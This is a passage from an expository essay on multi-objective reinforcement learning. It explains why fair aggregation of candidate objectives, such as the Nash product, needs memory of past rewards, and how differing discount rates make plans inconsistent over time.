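An agent that forgets past rewards can do much worse than one that remembers them. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* describes a task with *n* users in which one user, chosen at random, first receives a reward of 1. The agent then chooses one user to leave out and gives 1 to each of the others. If it remembers who received the first reward, it leaves that user out and everyone ends with 1, so the Nash product is 1. An agent whose choice depends only on the present situation leaves out the right user with probability 1/*n*. Otherwise someone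 ends with nothing and the product is zero. With ten users, forgetting cuts the expected product from 1 to 0.1.

Having to remember what has already happened makes the problem hard to solve. The same paper proves that no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best expected Nash product in general, even when nothing is random (assuming, as most computer scientists do, that P is not equal to NP). The proof turns a known hard problem, sharing out indivisible items, into a series of decisions. At each step the agent gives one item to one of several users who value the items differently, and the final product depends on the whole series. This is a precise version of the difficulty a moral parliament faces when it decides everything in one sitting, since the best use of one item depends on who gets the rest.

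The difficulty depends on the number of candidates. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) extend the Bellman equation so that the value of a situation also depends on the rewards earned so far and the time left. Their algorithm rounds the running totals to points on a grid so it doesn't have to track every possible history. They prove that it can get as close to the best result as one likes in a manageable time, provided the number of candidates is fixed and the rule for combining them doesn't jump when the totals change slightly. But the grid grows exponentially with the number of candidates. With 100 points for each, two candidates need 10,000 combinations and ten need 10²⁰.

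Kim and colleagues recover a sum over steps by changing the reward. With Nash bargaining, the new reward for a step is the logarithm of the totals after it minus the logarithm of the totals before it. These differences add up to the logarithm of the final totals, so standard learning methods work again, provided that the agent observes the running totals. Including the totals also means the agent needs more data, because it has to learn what to do in each place for each possible history of rewards.

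In their simulated taxi with two groups of passengers, an agent trained on the totals of each run consistently served both groups. In a situation where it had already served the first group three times, it turned to the second. An agent trained on totals averaged across runs served only one group in each run, and balanced the groups by changing which one it served from run to run.

The average-first version is easier to compute. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* reports that an efficient method exists for it, and *FairDICE* (2025) learns such policies from fixed data. A designer who wants to avoid the coin toss therefore has to solve the harder version.

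*Welfare Q-Learning*, introduced in the 2022 paper, takes less computation. It keeps a separate estimate of future reward for each user. At each step the agent adds the rewards so far to these estimates and picks the action with the highest combined welfare. The estimates provably converge, but the resulting plan isn't guaranteed to be the best one. In the paper's taxi simulation, the method achieved the highest Nash product of those tested. The weighted sum did worst, even with the best weights, because no set of weights led the taxi to serve every group.

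### Why the average escapes

An agent that maximises the average can add up rewards in either order:

Σᵢ pᵢ (Σₜ rᵢₜ) = Σₜ (Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢₜ)

Here rᵢₜ is the reward that candidate *i* gives at step *t*. The left side totals each candidate's rewards and then averages them, while the right side averages at each step and then totals. Past rewards are the same for every remaining option, so they drop out of the comparison. In Jenny's case, letting two die beats killing by 9 points on average whichever charity she supports, and reducing extinction risk beats helping the homeless by 9 whatever she decides about the killing.

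This depends on the candidates agreeing that the decisions are separate, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note. If a candidate scored the two choices well only in combination, an agent would need to consider them together under any rule. The result also depends on the agent using the same exchange rate between the candidates throughout. If Jenny rescaled each theory to run from 0 to 1 within each choice, the theories would cancel out and her options would tie on average both times. If she rescaled them once over all four combinations, the compromise would have the highest average. Newberry and Ord observe that this choice between narrow and broad rescaling is closely related to their dilemma about sittings.

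The candidates must also discount the future at the same rate. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates the problem with different rates using an agent that adds the values of work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, and each day of delay halves its value. A day of work is worth 0.3, and each day of delay multiplies its value by 0.9.

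| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. The next day the table is the same, so it plays again, and it ends up with the worst of the four plans. Pitis proves that this is a general problem. If candidates may discount at different rates, no combined reward that depends only on the present situation can satisfy the axioms of expected utility, rank two options equally whenever all the candidates do, and keep tomorrow's preferences consistent with today's.

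The agent can fix this by remembering one extra number for each candidate. On the first day, it counts the next day's play at half its value and the next day's work at 0.9 of its value. If it carries those weights forward, play is worth 0.25 on the second day and work 0.27, so it starts work as planned. Two reward functions learned from the same data could easily discount the future at different rates, and an averaging agent would then need to keep a record too, though a much smaller one than Nash bargaining requires.
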